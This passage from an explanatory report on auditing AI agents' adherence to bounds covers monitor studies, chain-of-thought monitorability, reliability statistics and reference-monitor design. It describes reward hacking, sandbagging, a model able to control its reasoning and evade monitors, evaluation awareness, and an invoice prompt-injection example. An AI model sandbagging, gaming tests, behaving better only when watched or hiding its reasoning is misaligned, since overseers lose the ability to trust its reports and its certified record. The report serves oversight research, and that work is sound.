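METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR used the 2,690 runs that people had reviewed to test monitors for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task in a way its designers didn't intend, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly. When METR allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of benign runs, the best monitors detected 80 to 90 per cent of the runs that showed these behaviors.

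For the invented company, that setting would produce the 50,000 false alerts. METR considers such monitors useful where people can review some false alarms, but sees significant room for improvement where only very few are acceptable. It also warns that the recall figures are not sufficient evidence that monitors can detect real risks. Its staff had found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking but no severe unprompted sandbagging, so they instructed models to misbehave. The resulting misbehavior was often obvious.

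A more recent experiment, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), tested six openly available models as monitors of an agent that works with simulated medical records. The monitors judged 193 correct runs and 416 faulty copies of them, each with one clinical error. When they received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they received the full run, including the data that the medical record system had returned, they flagged 6 per cent of the correct runs and flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often.

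Performance varied widely by type of error. The table compares the majority verdict of the six models with the verdict of a rule-based checker, a conventional program that applies fixed tests to each step.

| Planted error | Caught by a majority of models | Caught by the rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Action on the wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
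| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% |
| Order that contradicts a test result | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported as done but not done | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 100% | 0% |
| All 416 errors | 87% | 71% |

The overall figure of 87 per cent would mislead anyone who cared mainly about misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that called a faulty run safe. In 9 of them, the model's explanation mentioned that the reported value conflicted with the record but did not treat the conflict as a reason to raise an alarm. A monitor's instructions should therefore state which findings require a flag.

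Together, the models and the rule-based checker caught 97 per cent of the errors, because each covered types that the other missed. Adding more models of a similar kind helped much less. Combining all six raised the gap between faulty and correct runs to only 85 points, from 81 for the best single model. Mohammadi likewise found no measurable gain from asking one model three times and taking a majority vote. Two monitors with 90 per cent recall would jointly miss only 1 per cent of violations if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they failed on the same runs.

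These experiments contain far more violations than a well-run service would. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, only 25 per cent of the warnings from Ghafouri's best model would be real. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39 to 58 per cent of alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs, a share that depends on how common unsafe runs are in the test data. If the invented company's million runs include one violation and 1,000 false alerts, at least 99.9 per cent of the alerts will be false, even though the monitor wrongly flags a much smaller share of safe runs than the monitors in the experiments do.

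Neither METR's software tasks nor Ghafouri's medical records closely resemble the company's office work. The figures from those two studies are useful for choosing a monitor and anticipating its weak points, but the examiner has to measure recall again with the company's own runs and bound.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text if the record includes it. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

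Whether the agent's reasoning helps reveal a violation depends on the type of violation. METR found that it was essential for detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no other trace, but made little difference for reward hacking, which is visible in the code the agent writes. In Ghafouri's experiment, adding the reasoning did not improve overall detection, and for misreported values it made faulty runs harder to distinguish from correct ones, narrowing the gap between them by 18 points. The commands and the servers' logs are the most useful evidence for the bound on approved systems, but for the bound on deception, the reasoning may be the only evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

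Even then, the examiner may be unable to tell deception from an honest mistake, a difficulty *Misalignment classifiers* also describes. Planting more cases would not solve this, because the examiner could not label them correctly.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured monitorability by having a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly in 2025. Emmons and colleagues intend this measure for ordinary behaviour and recommend separate tests with models that are trying to evade detection.

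Another approach is to change something in the prompt that may affect the answer, then check whether a monitor can detect the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test, with 30 responses to each prompt with the change and 30 without it. The developers used some responses to select suitable problems and others to calculate the score, because using the same responses for both would have exaggerated the effect.

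*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual score as the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of clean cases it leaves unflagged. The score is rightly zero for a monitor that flags everything, but it is a poor guide to an examiner's workload. At 90 per cent recall, a monitor with a 5 per cent false alarm rate scores 0.855 and one with a 0.1 per cent rate scores 0.899. In the running example, the first would produce 50,000 false alerts and the second 1,000.

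On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Astra's system card, a technical safety document, calls the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's standard evaluations show the decrease, according to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

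The model sometimes evaded its monitors in separate tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It also concludes that auditors of AI behaviour need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This fits OpenAI's other evidence that the model behaves better, but flags alone can't establish it. The number would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's recall fell from 90 to 45 per cent. Similarly, if the invented company changes its model in April, fewer alerts from April to June might mean fewer violations or lower recall. The examiner therefore has to plant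 cases in runs from both models and report recall for each.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped models, which repeat part of their internal computation before producing text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called for an industry standard on monitorability.

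*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives early, mixed evidence from two small models. As the number of loops increased, the reasoning stayed about equally informative on most tasks but became less informative on some technical questions under stress tests. Monitors that received only the model's actions did much worse than those that received its reasoning. On one legal task, their score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 per cent as the number of loops rose from four to eight, but stayed above 95 per cent for the larger model.

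An examiner may not have the system's reasoning. METR had reasoning for only 4,426 of its 10,919 runs, and a company that rents its model receives only what the supplier chooses to release. An examiner who plans to use the reasoning as evidence should confirm before the period starts that the operator will receive and keep it.

### Combining monitors, reviewers and samples

For the running example, the examiner would start by writing the monitor's instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a workable procedure from a study of real coding agents. The researchers defined each behaviour, listed steps for deciding whether it was present, gave worked examples, and let the monitor mark a run as a "tough call". They tried the instructions on 100 random runs, read the cases flagged as severe, compared the results with a small set labelled by hand, and revised the instructions.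 A second model, from a different company, then challenged the severe cases.

A second model that removes false alarms can also remove real violations, so the examiner should measure recall on what remains after both models have run. The planted cases for this measurement must be new, because reusing cases that were used to improve the instructions will make the measured recall too high.

Next, the examiner screens all 1,000,000 runs, using simple programs for whatever fixed rules can check and a language model for the rest. Suppose this produces 1,000 alerts. Two people read each one independently and record whether it is a violation, a false alarm or undecided. An undecided alert can't count as clean, so the examiner has to either find further evidence, such as the target server's log, or report the alert as undecided. If there are more alerts than the reviewers have time to read, the examiner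 should not quietly make the monitor less sensitive, because the recall measured at the old setting would no longer apply.

The examiner then reads some of the 999,000 runs that the monitor did not flag, which should include the high-risk group of 20,000. Suppose, as before, that the monitor can recognise 70 per cent of possible violations and catches 90 per cent of those, but none of the other 30 per cent. If half of the violations it cannot recognise would be in the high-risk group, and careful readers would spot them, finding no violations there lowers the probability of a violation from 8.5 to 5.2 per cent. Reading 20,000 runs takes about 1,700 hours, so the examiner would do this only for a group that there is good reason to consider high-risk.

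Reviewers draw the rest of their reading at random from across the days, servers and model versions of the period. If they read 3,000 of about a million unflagged runs and all are clean, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor missed violations in at most about 1,000 runs. If only one run contains a missed violation, the sample has just a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The sample is meant to reveal a common type of violation that the monitor doesn't recognise and that nobody thought to plant.

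If the sample contains a violation, the behaviour claim is false, and the monitor has probably missed others. At the sample's rate of one violation in 3,000 runs, there would be about 333 among the unflagged runs. The examiner should find out why the monitor missed the violation, add that type of violation to the monitor's instructions and the planted cases, screen the whole record again, and draw a new sample. Deleting that run from the count and keeping the old recall figure would leave an estimated 332 other violations in the record.

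## What a period without violations supports

If an examiner has read every run in the period and judged each one correctly, the behaviour claim needs no statistics. Statistics are necessary for runs that nobody examined, such as the 700 from May that left no log, and for future runs. The bank about to give the agent access to its databases cares about the future runs, and has to infer how the agent will behave in them from the clean runs before 30 June.

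### The rule of three

The formula that gave the limits for the examiner's samples also works for runs the agent has yet to make under the same conditions, provided every run has the same small probability *p* of a violation and the result of one run doesn't affect any other. The chance that *n* runs are all clean, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives a simple limit:

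*e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 1,000,000 clean runs, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent commits a violation in at most about 3 runs per million. If the true rate were 3 per million, the next million runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. The clean half-year is therefore compatible with a violation rate of zero, but also with a rate high enough to make a violation in the next half-year almost certain.

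An upper limit on a rate doesn't tell the bank how likely a clean second half-year is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a calculation that does. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate, and update that ignorance after a time *t₀* without failure. The probability of a further time *t* without failure is then:

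*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half. If we count runs instead of hours, the company's next million runs have a 50 per cent chance of all being clean, and the next 10,000 have a 99 per cent chance. To be 99 per cent sure that the next million will all be clean, the company would need a record of 99 million clean runs, which would take almost 50 years at its present pace. The 50 per cent differs from the 5 per cent above because it is an average over all possible violation rates, with more weight on those that fit a clean record, whereas the 5 per cent applies to a rate of exactly 3 per million.

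Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as flight controls, for which aviation authorities allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would have to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on one machine, before expecting an even chance of another billion. In another of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but the tester has time for only a thousand. A thousand hours add so little evidence that the tester must be nearly that confident in the system before the test begins.

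### Operating histories in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level is a range of allowed failure rates. Annex D of Part 7, which is non-binding guidance, gives how much failure-free operation existing software needs for each level.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) and *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) give versions of these figures that differ by a factor of ten. The table shows both at 95 per cent confidence. "Demands" are occasions when the software has to act, and "hours" apply to software that works continuously.

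| Level | Clean demands, Daniels and Tudor | Clean demands, Ladkin | Clean hours, Daniels and Tudor | Clean hours, Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion | 300 million |

The rule of three explains the difference. SIL 4 allows between one failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. Ruling out the lower rate takes 300,000 demands without a failure, and ruling out the higher rate takes 30,000. Daniels and Tudor, who present their table as the one in Annex D, give the history needed to rule out the lower rate in each range, while Ladkin gives the history for the higher rate. Both sets of figures are arithmetically correct, so an operator that claims a "SIL 4 history" should state which failure rate it means.

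One entry in Daniels and Tudor's table looks like a misprint. For continuous software at SIL 1, they give 460,000 hours at 99 per cent confidence but 3 million hours at 95 per cent. Higher confidence can't require a shorter history, and based on the pattern in the other rows, the 99 per cent figure should probably be 4.6 million.

The choice between demands and hours can matter more than the factor of ten. If each of the invented company's runs counts as a demand, a million clean runs exceed even the stricter SIL 4 figure. But if each run takes 2.4 minutes, the same record amounts to 40,000 hours, which falls short of the looser figure for SIL 1. The demand figures suit functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, so they don't automatically apply to an agent that works all day.

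Nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software, suggests that they may give the same confidence in a further 100,000 hours without a failure. That is too strong, because at a rate of exactly one failure in 100,000 hours, a period of that length would pass without a failure only 37 per cent of the time.

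### The runs that nobody observed

Suppose the examiner has seen only 600,000 of the 1,000,000 runs, chosen at random, and found no violations. What is the probability that the other 400,000 also had none?

The philosopher Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, solved this problem for a bag of counters. The bag holds *n* counters, and someone draws *m* of them without putting any back. All *m* are white. If every possible number of white counters, from 0 to *n*, was equally likely at the outset, the probability that the whole bag is white is:

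*(m + 1) / (n + 1)*

Zabell (1989) gives a short proof in *The Rule of Succession*. Before the first draw, the *n* + 1 possible totals are equally likely, so "all *n* are white" has probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, "the first *m* are white" has probability 1/(*m* + 1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives Broad's result.

For the invented company, the probability that all 400,000 unseen runs were clean is 600,001 ÷ 1,000,001, or 60 per cent, which is also the coverage. The probability that the next single run is clean is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), or 99.9998 per cent. A record can thus justify near certainty about one run but little confidence that all 400,000 were clean. If the million past runs and the next million are treated as one set, Broad's formula also gives the 50 per cent that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave for the next half-year.

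Broad's result depends on what he called a fair selection, meaning that every counter was equally likely to be drawn. If the non-white counters had collected in a pocket of the bag, a long series of white ones would be misleading. Broad also worked out an upper limit for a selection that isn't fair. Suppose the 400,000 unseen runs belong to customers who refused access, so none of them could have been sampled. An examiner who knows nothing about those runs can assign a probability of at most 1 in 400,001 that all of them were clean. Real examiners are rarely so ignorant, since they know the same agent served everyone. Without that knowledge, the 600,000 sampled runs would not justify a higher probability.

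The 700 unlogged runs from May are a milder case. If they were a random selection from 1,000,700 runs, Broad's formula would give a 99.93 per cent chance that all 700 were clean. But they all came from the server with the full disk, and whatever filled the disk may also have changed what the agent did.

### A positive probability for "never"

Broad concluded that a law of nature such as "all crows are black" stays very improbable however many black crows people see, because nobody can examine more than a tiny share of all crows. According to Zabell, contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability, and it helped prompt the early work of Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys in 1919.

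Wrinch and Jeffreys replied by rejecting the assumption that every total number of violations is equally likely. Under that assumption, "no violation in a million runs" starts with a probability of about one in a million, and almost nobody believes that about an agent behind a working filter. They held that a general law should start with its own positive probability, which doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) traces a rule of this kind to the biologist Haldane in 1932, and a version for finite populations to Jeffreys a year later.

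Suppose the examiner gives a probability of one half to the system never having violated its bounds, and spreads the other half evenly over all possible numbers of violations, as Broad did. 600,000 clean runs are certain if there were no violations, but have a probability of only 1 in 600,001 under the even spread. After seeing them, the examiner is more than 99.999 per cent sure that the other 400,000 runs were clean too.

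This result is too optimistic because of the even spread, which gives half its weight to agents that commit violations in more than half of their runs. A short look at the record would rule those agents out. The even spread also gives hardly any weight to an agent that commits a single violation, which is the possibility that worries the customer. If the agent were instead equally likely to have committed no violation or exactly one, a single violation would have a 40 per cent chance of being among the unseen runs. When the examined runs are all clean, the probability that the unseen runs contain a violation is then 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or 29 per cent, so the examiner can be only 71 per cent sure that they were clean too.

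The same 600,000 clean runs have now supported answers of 60 per cent, 71 per cent and almost 100 per cent, and the calculation can't establish which is right. In a 1920 sequel, Broad concluded that strong belief in a law requires some further proposition about nature as well as the laws of probability. For an AI agent, that proposition would concern its design, for example that the network has no route to any machine outside the approved list.

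Engineers express "never" as the probability that a program contains no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the probability of perfection in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper. They point out that good development practice aims to avoid and remove faults, or to prove that there are none. It therefore supports a belief that the program is perfect, but does not directly support a particular failure rate, such as one in 10,000.

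The *Specialist Architecture* chapter shows how a modest belief of this kind can support a much stronger claim. It describes a system with two channels, a complex one that does the work and a very simple one that brings the system to a safe state if the complex one fails. Suppose the complex channel fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Assume cautiously that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The two together then fail once in a million demands. The assessor adds an allowance of 1 in 100,000 for causes that defeat both channels at once, which brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000.

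The agent and its filter resemble such a pair, because the agent usually follows its instructions and the filter blocks most of what gets through. But multiplying the two small numbers would leave out the allowance for shared causes, which makes up ten elevenths of the total. The filter had no rule against the command relayed in April, so it gave no protection the one time it was needed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

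Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs an examiner can defend, and arranges the remaining probability in the way least favourable to the claim. An examiner may be able to defend the statement "there is an even chance that this agent can never commit a violation", but hardly anyone could defend a probability for every possible violation rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points to work of this kind that combines an operating history with evidence that the software is fault-free. The 71 per cent above is such a result, because it is based on the case of a single violation, which is the most likely to escape a 60 per cent sample.

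The method also works for the future. Let *θ* be the prior probability that the agent never commits a violation. If it can, let *x* be the probability that it gets through a million runs cleanly. After one clean million, the probability of at least one violation in the next million is:

*(1 − θ) · x · (1 − x) / (θ + (1 − θ) · x)*

With *θ* = 0.5, this expression is largest when *x* is 0.414, or about 0.9 violations per million runs. The maximum falls there because an agent with a much higher rate would probably have committed a violation already, and one with a much lower rate would probably not commit one in the next half-year. At this rate, the probability of a violation in the next half-year is 17 per cent, so the bank can be at least 83 per cent sure that there will be none, provided the agent, its work and its surroundings stay the same.

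| Prior probability of "never" | Worst-case probability of a violation in the next million runs, before any record | The same, after 1,000,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

A million clean runs help in every row, but an examiner who starts with a prior of 10 per cent ends in a worse position than one who starts at 50 per cent and has seen no runs. Much of the work is therefore justifying the prior, and a developer's past success gives it only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the next project succeeds with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the company's four earlier agents all kept within their bounds, the probability that the fifth will do so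 is five in six. This is probably optimistic, since it treats the new agent as the same kind of product as the old ones.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that runs are independent once the rate is fixed. In software reliability, Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to runs that may be correlated. They found that a long period of operation without failure can then make an assessor less confident that the failure rate is low enough.

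A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a customer will accept one violation per million runs. The examiner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent has exactly this rate, with independent violations, and a 20 per cent chance that its violations come in bursts. A burst happens in one half-year out of a hundred and produces 1,000 violations. At a million runs per half-year, that averages 10 violations per million runs, ten times what the customer will accept.

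The acceptable agent has no violations in 37 per cent of half-years, while the unacceptable agent, whose violations come in bursts, has none in 99 per cent. A half-year without violations is therefore evidence that the agent is the unacceptable one. The examiner's confidence that the agent is acceptable falls from 80 to 60 per cent after one such half-year, and to 36 per cent after a second.

This happens because the examiner was 80 per cent confident that the violation rate was small but positive, and such a rate should have produced a violation sooner or later. If the examiner had instead been 80 per cent confident that violations never occur, a clean record would have raised that confidence slightly. Bursts of violations are also a realistic worry for AI agents. Thousands of runs may share one set of instructions or read the same web page, so a single bad sentence can affect them all at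 around the same time.

### Can these statistics apply to software at all?

Daniels and Tudor argue that most of this work is based on the false assumption that running a program is like tossing a coin, with the same chance of success each time. A faulty program fails every time the triggering conditions occur and never otherwise, unlike a metal part, which wears out at a rate that engineers can measure.

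The first objection concerns state, meaning what a program remembers from earlier runs. A program with a 16-bit counter might work correctly 65,535 times, making anyone who had watched it very confident, and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

They also object that the environment changes. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Similarly, they deny that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because the first test doesn't establish that any copy can run for two hours.

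An operating history also applies only to the version that produced it, so Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the system, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. They would restart it after a failure too, because a program that ran for 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs probably has more faults than one that never failed. Littlewood and Strigini support this with data from a command and control system in which engineers repaired a fault after each failure. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th, because the remaining faults were the ones that rarely caused failures. If the invented company finds a violation in April and repairs the cause, its clean history starts in April.

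Ladkin and Littlewood had already addressed the point about state in 2015. They argue that the randomness comes from the input. The program may be perfectly predictable, but nobody knows when it will next receive an input that it handles wrongly. They accept that the program's response must not depend on state left over from earlier runs, but argue that more software meets this condition than one might think. For example, a device that detects rapid heating has to remember recent temperatures, but an engineer can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input if the device has no other memory. Software that returns to a fixed starting state after each task also meets the condition.

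An AI agent could qualify on this ground if it begins every run with an empty memory, but not if it keeps notes between runs or edits a database and reads it again the next day. In those last two cases, the examiner would have to treat a much longer stretch of work, perhaps a customer's whole half-year, as a single input. With 250 customers, the company would have 250 observations without a violation, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.2 per cent per customer per half-year.

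On the other objections, Ladkin and Littlewood mostly agree with their critics. They require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In one of their examples, a rare combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode. If a new user occasionally sends that combination, the software fails, even though its working conditions otherwise match the old ones. In another example, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working.

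They also require that someone noticed every past failure. Ladkin concludes that using logs to establish the reliability of a whole operating system this way is nearly infeasible, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never repeats.

So both sides think that few operating histories meet the conditions, but they disagree about what to do next. Daniels and Tudor would prove the software correct with formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking a program before it runs. Tudor's company sells tools for this, though the argument doesn't depend on that. They also cite nearly 30 years of airline service under an aviation standard that sets no failure rate for software. In that time, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. But relying on this record is also an inference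 from a long period without failures, and the record leaves out accidents in which the software correctly followed a dangerous requirement. Daniels and Tudor name several, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities against critics who would abandon them. They argue that uncertainty about a system remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that comparing development practices requires some estimate of how often each one fails. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, so the doubt is less about the number of tests than about whether the simulation is realistic and the check for failures is trustworthy. These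 arguments give an examiner good reason to calculate the probabilities and to state alongside them every condition on which they depend.

### Which assumptions AI systems break

Frequent model updates break the assumption that the same system will be running in future. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, changed its default model between two annual audits. If the violation rate varied between versions but runs were otherwise independent, a million runs without a violation still imply, at 95 per cent confidence, an average of at most 3 violations per million over that period. The upper limit for the latest version alone is much higher, because that version made only some of the runs. If the invented company updated its agent every two weeks, each of 13 versions would have made about 77,000 runs, and the upper limit for the last one would be 39 violations per million. A version released on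 1 July would have no history, so applying the earlier record to it would depend on an argument that the change was too small to matter.

The assumption that inputs stay the same fails when the users change. Suppose 3,000 of the million runs were payroll tasks, all without violations. The upper limit on the violation rate for payroll tasks is then 1 in 1,000. If a new customer brings 200,000 payroll tasks in the second half of the year, up to 200 violations would be compatible with the first half's perfect record. An operator can reduce this problem by reporting the number of clean runs for each kind of task, so that customers can check the tasks they plan to use.

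Adversaries choose their inputs, which breaks the assumption that dangerous inputs arrive at random and independently. Perhaps only one request in a billion would make the agent leave the approved list. Ordinary users would almost never send it, but an attacker can search for it and then send it a thousand times. A period without violations may mean only that nobody had found the request by the end of it, or that nobody had tried. Simulated attacks provide some of the missing evidence. If the agent resisted all 5,000 attacks in a round of tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 per cent on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. Real attackers will also use attacks that the testers left out.

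The upper limit on the violation rate assumes that every failure is noticed, but even the best monitors in METR's tests missed some of what they were looking for. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of every kind of violation, a million runs without a confirmed alert count as only 900,000, and the upper limit rises only slightly, from 3.0 to 3.3 per million. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of violation, a million runs without an alert provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs, and its upper limit is 100 per cent.

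Some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern evaluators raised with NPR. This is known as evaluation awareness, and it means the tested runs may not represent the others. Suppose an agent passes all 10,000 tests in two quarterly rounds, which gives an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on its violation rate. If it recognised 95 per cent of the tests and would have behaved well in those whatever it does elsewhere, only the other 500 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 0.6 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no upper limit. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the agent would recognise those too.

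An examiner could check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but finding none is weak evidence if the model, like GPT-6 Astra, has some control over what it writes there. Nor does a remark that it suspects a test prove that the suspicion changed its behaviour, since the model may act as it would have anyway. Comparing its behaviour on realistic tests with its behaviour on real work of the same kind is more informative than counting such remarks.

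A record of real work avoids most of this difficulty, provided the agent can't tell certified work from any other. An office agent that reads its company's documents may find the contract with the examiner, which gives the certified period as 1 January to 30 June. If the agent took more care between those dates, the certificate would be true but would still mislead the bank about the agent's behavior in July. The company can keep the contract out of the agent's reach, and the examiner can read some runs from unannounced weeks.

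## Showing that the system could not have crossed the bound

Before looking at any runs, the examiner estimated how likely it was that the agent could never commit a violation, and the bank's confidence in the next half-year depended heavily on that estimate. Examining the system's design can justify a high estimate. If the agent's servers could not reach an address outside the approved list, none of the million runs reached one, and neither did the 700 runs in May that left no log. To establish this, the examiner would have to study the one barrier that blocks those addresses instead of a million runs.

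### A check that every action has to pass

In computer security, such a barrier is called a reference monitor, and James Anderson set out the standard description in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each request a program makes to use a resource, and allows or refuses it. The program must have no way around the monitor, nobody may alter the monitor without authority, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works. Unlike a monitor that reads runs and flags suspected violations, a reference monitor acts before the requested action happens.

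The invented company's filter could be a reference monitor. The agent's servers would need to have no network route except through the filter, even for domain lookups or error reports. The agent's account could have no rights over the filter or the list, which matters for an agent whose job includes updating databases. Comparing an address with a list takes perhaps a few hundred lines of code, so an engineer can read all of it. A language model that decides whether each connection seems appropriate would not qualify, because nobody can verify how it will answer every request.

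The hub Salfeld-Nebgen describes comes close to this design. It refuses by default and applies fixed rules, so the same facts always produce the same decision. But he points out that the hub only enforces the stated policy, and the organisation has to make sure the policy is right. An agent could also split a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted. The command relayed in April got past the filter in a similar way. Even a perfect filter therefore supports only the narrower bound, which covers the connections the agent itself opens.

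### Which bounds a check can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a mechanism that watches a program and stops it just before a step that would break the rule. The mechanism has to decide from the steps so far, without knowing what the program would do later or what happened in other executions. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, whose violations happen at an identifiable step, and not requirements such as a promise that the agent will eventually answer every customer.

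Some safety properties still can't be enforced by a check. "Answer every request within 24 hours" is one, because a check can't stop time from passing.

Schneider represents an enforceable rule as a simple state machine. The rule "the agent sends nothing over the network after it has read a payroll file" needs only two states. The machine starts in "not read" and moves to "read" when the agent opens a payroll file. In "read", it permits no sending. An examiner can verify a rule of this size by hand.

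The five bounds differ in how far a check can enforce them.

| Bound | Can a check enforce it? | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only approved systems | Yes, for connections the agent opens | The current list and control of every route out |
| Spend no more than £50,000 in total | Yes, if every payment passes through one check | A running total that includes payments in progress |
| Disclose no personal data | Partly | A list of permitted recipients and a way to recognise the data |
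| Treat like customers alike | Partly, for fixed decisions such as refunds | All earlier decisions and an exact definition of "alike" |
| Do not deceive the user | No | The agent's purpose and the user's likely conclusion, which the check can't observe |

To enforce the spending limit, the check has to reserve money before each payment. Otherwise, with £30 left, two runs could each request £20 at the same moment and both succeed. Equal treatment involves comparing several runs, but a check that stores every earlier decision can treat the half-year as one execution. The first customer's refund would then determine the result for every later customer in the same position, even if the first decision was wrong.

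A company can also enforce a stricter rule than the one it promised. If the agent can't send anything outside the customer's organisation, it can't disclose personal data to outsiders, but it also can't email a supplier. To limit deception, the company could have ordinary software, instead of the agent, write the message "file sent" after a transfer succeeds. This would make that message reliable, but the agent could still mislead the user in anything else it wrote.

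### Behaviour certificates in A2AS

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that includes "behavior certificates", files that list an agent's permissions for tools, files and other resources. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it during the run. An engineer could let the agent read certain files but write none, or run only approved commands. In one example, an attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The certificate limits the agent to reading, so it can't schedule the payment.

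This control works in the program's code, where it can inspect each request for a tool or a file, so it could meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Other parts of A2AS are written instructions to the model, such as to treat outside content as untrusted. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misinterpret these instructions or follow them only partly, so an examiner should not count them as a barrier.

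Someone writes the list of permissions before the agent runs, so it is not evidence of what happened. The developer can supply the list, or the operator can inspect the agent and sign the file without the developer. To rely on the list for January to June, the examiner would need evidence that the enforcing software loaded the right version in every run and that the agent had no other way to act. Even then, an agent permitted to send files to an approved server could send the wrong file. Neelou and colleagues warn that a misconfigured certificate can create a "false sense of security".

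### A safety case for the running example

An argument from design needs to be set out so that other people can check it. Safety-critical industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured and defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. A safety case states a claim, breaks it into smaller statements that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. A good one also lists reasons the argument could fail, with an answer to each or an admission that there is none yet.

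A short case for the invented company could have this claim:

*Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, the agent opened no connection to an address that was not on the approved list at the time.*

The argument has four steps:

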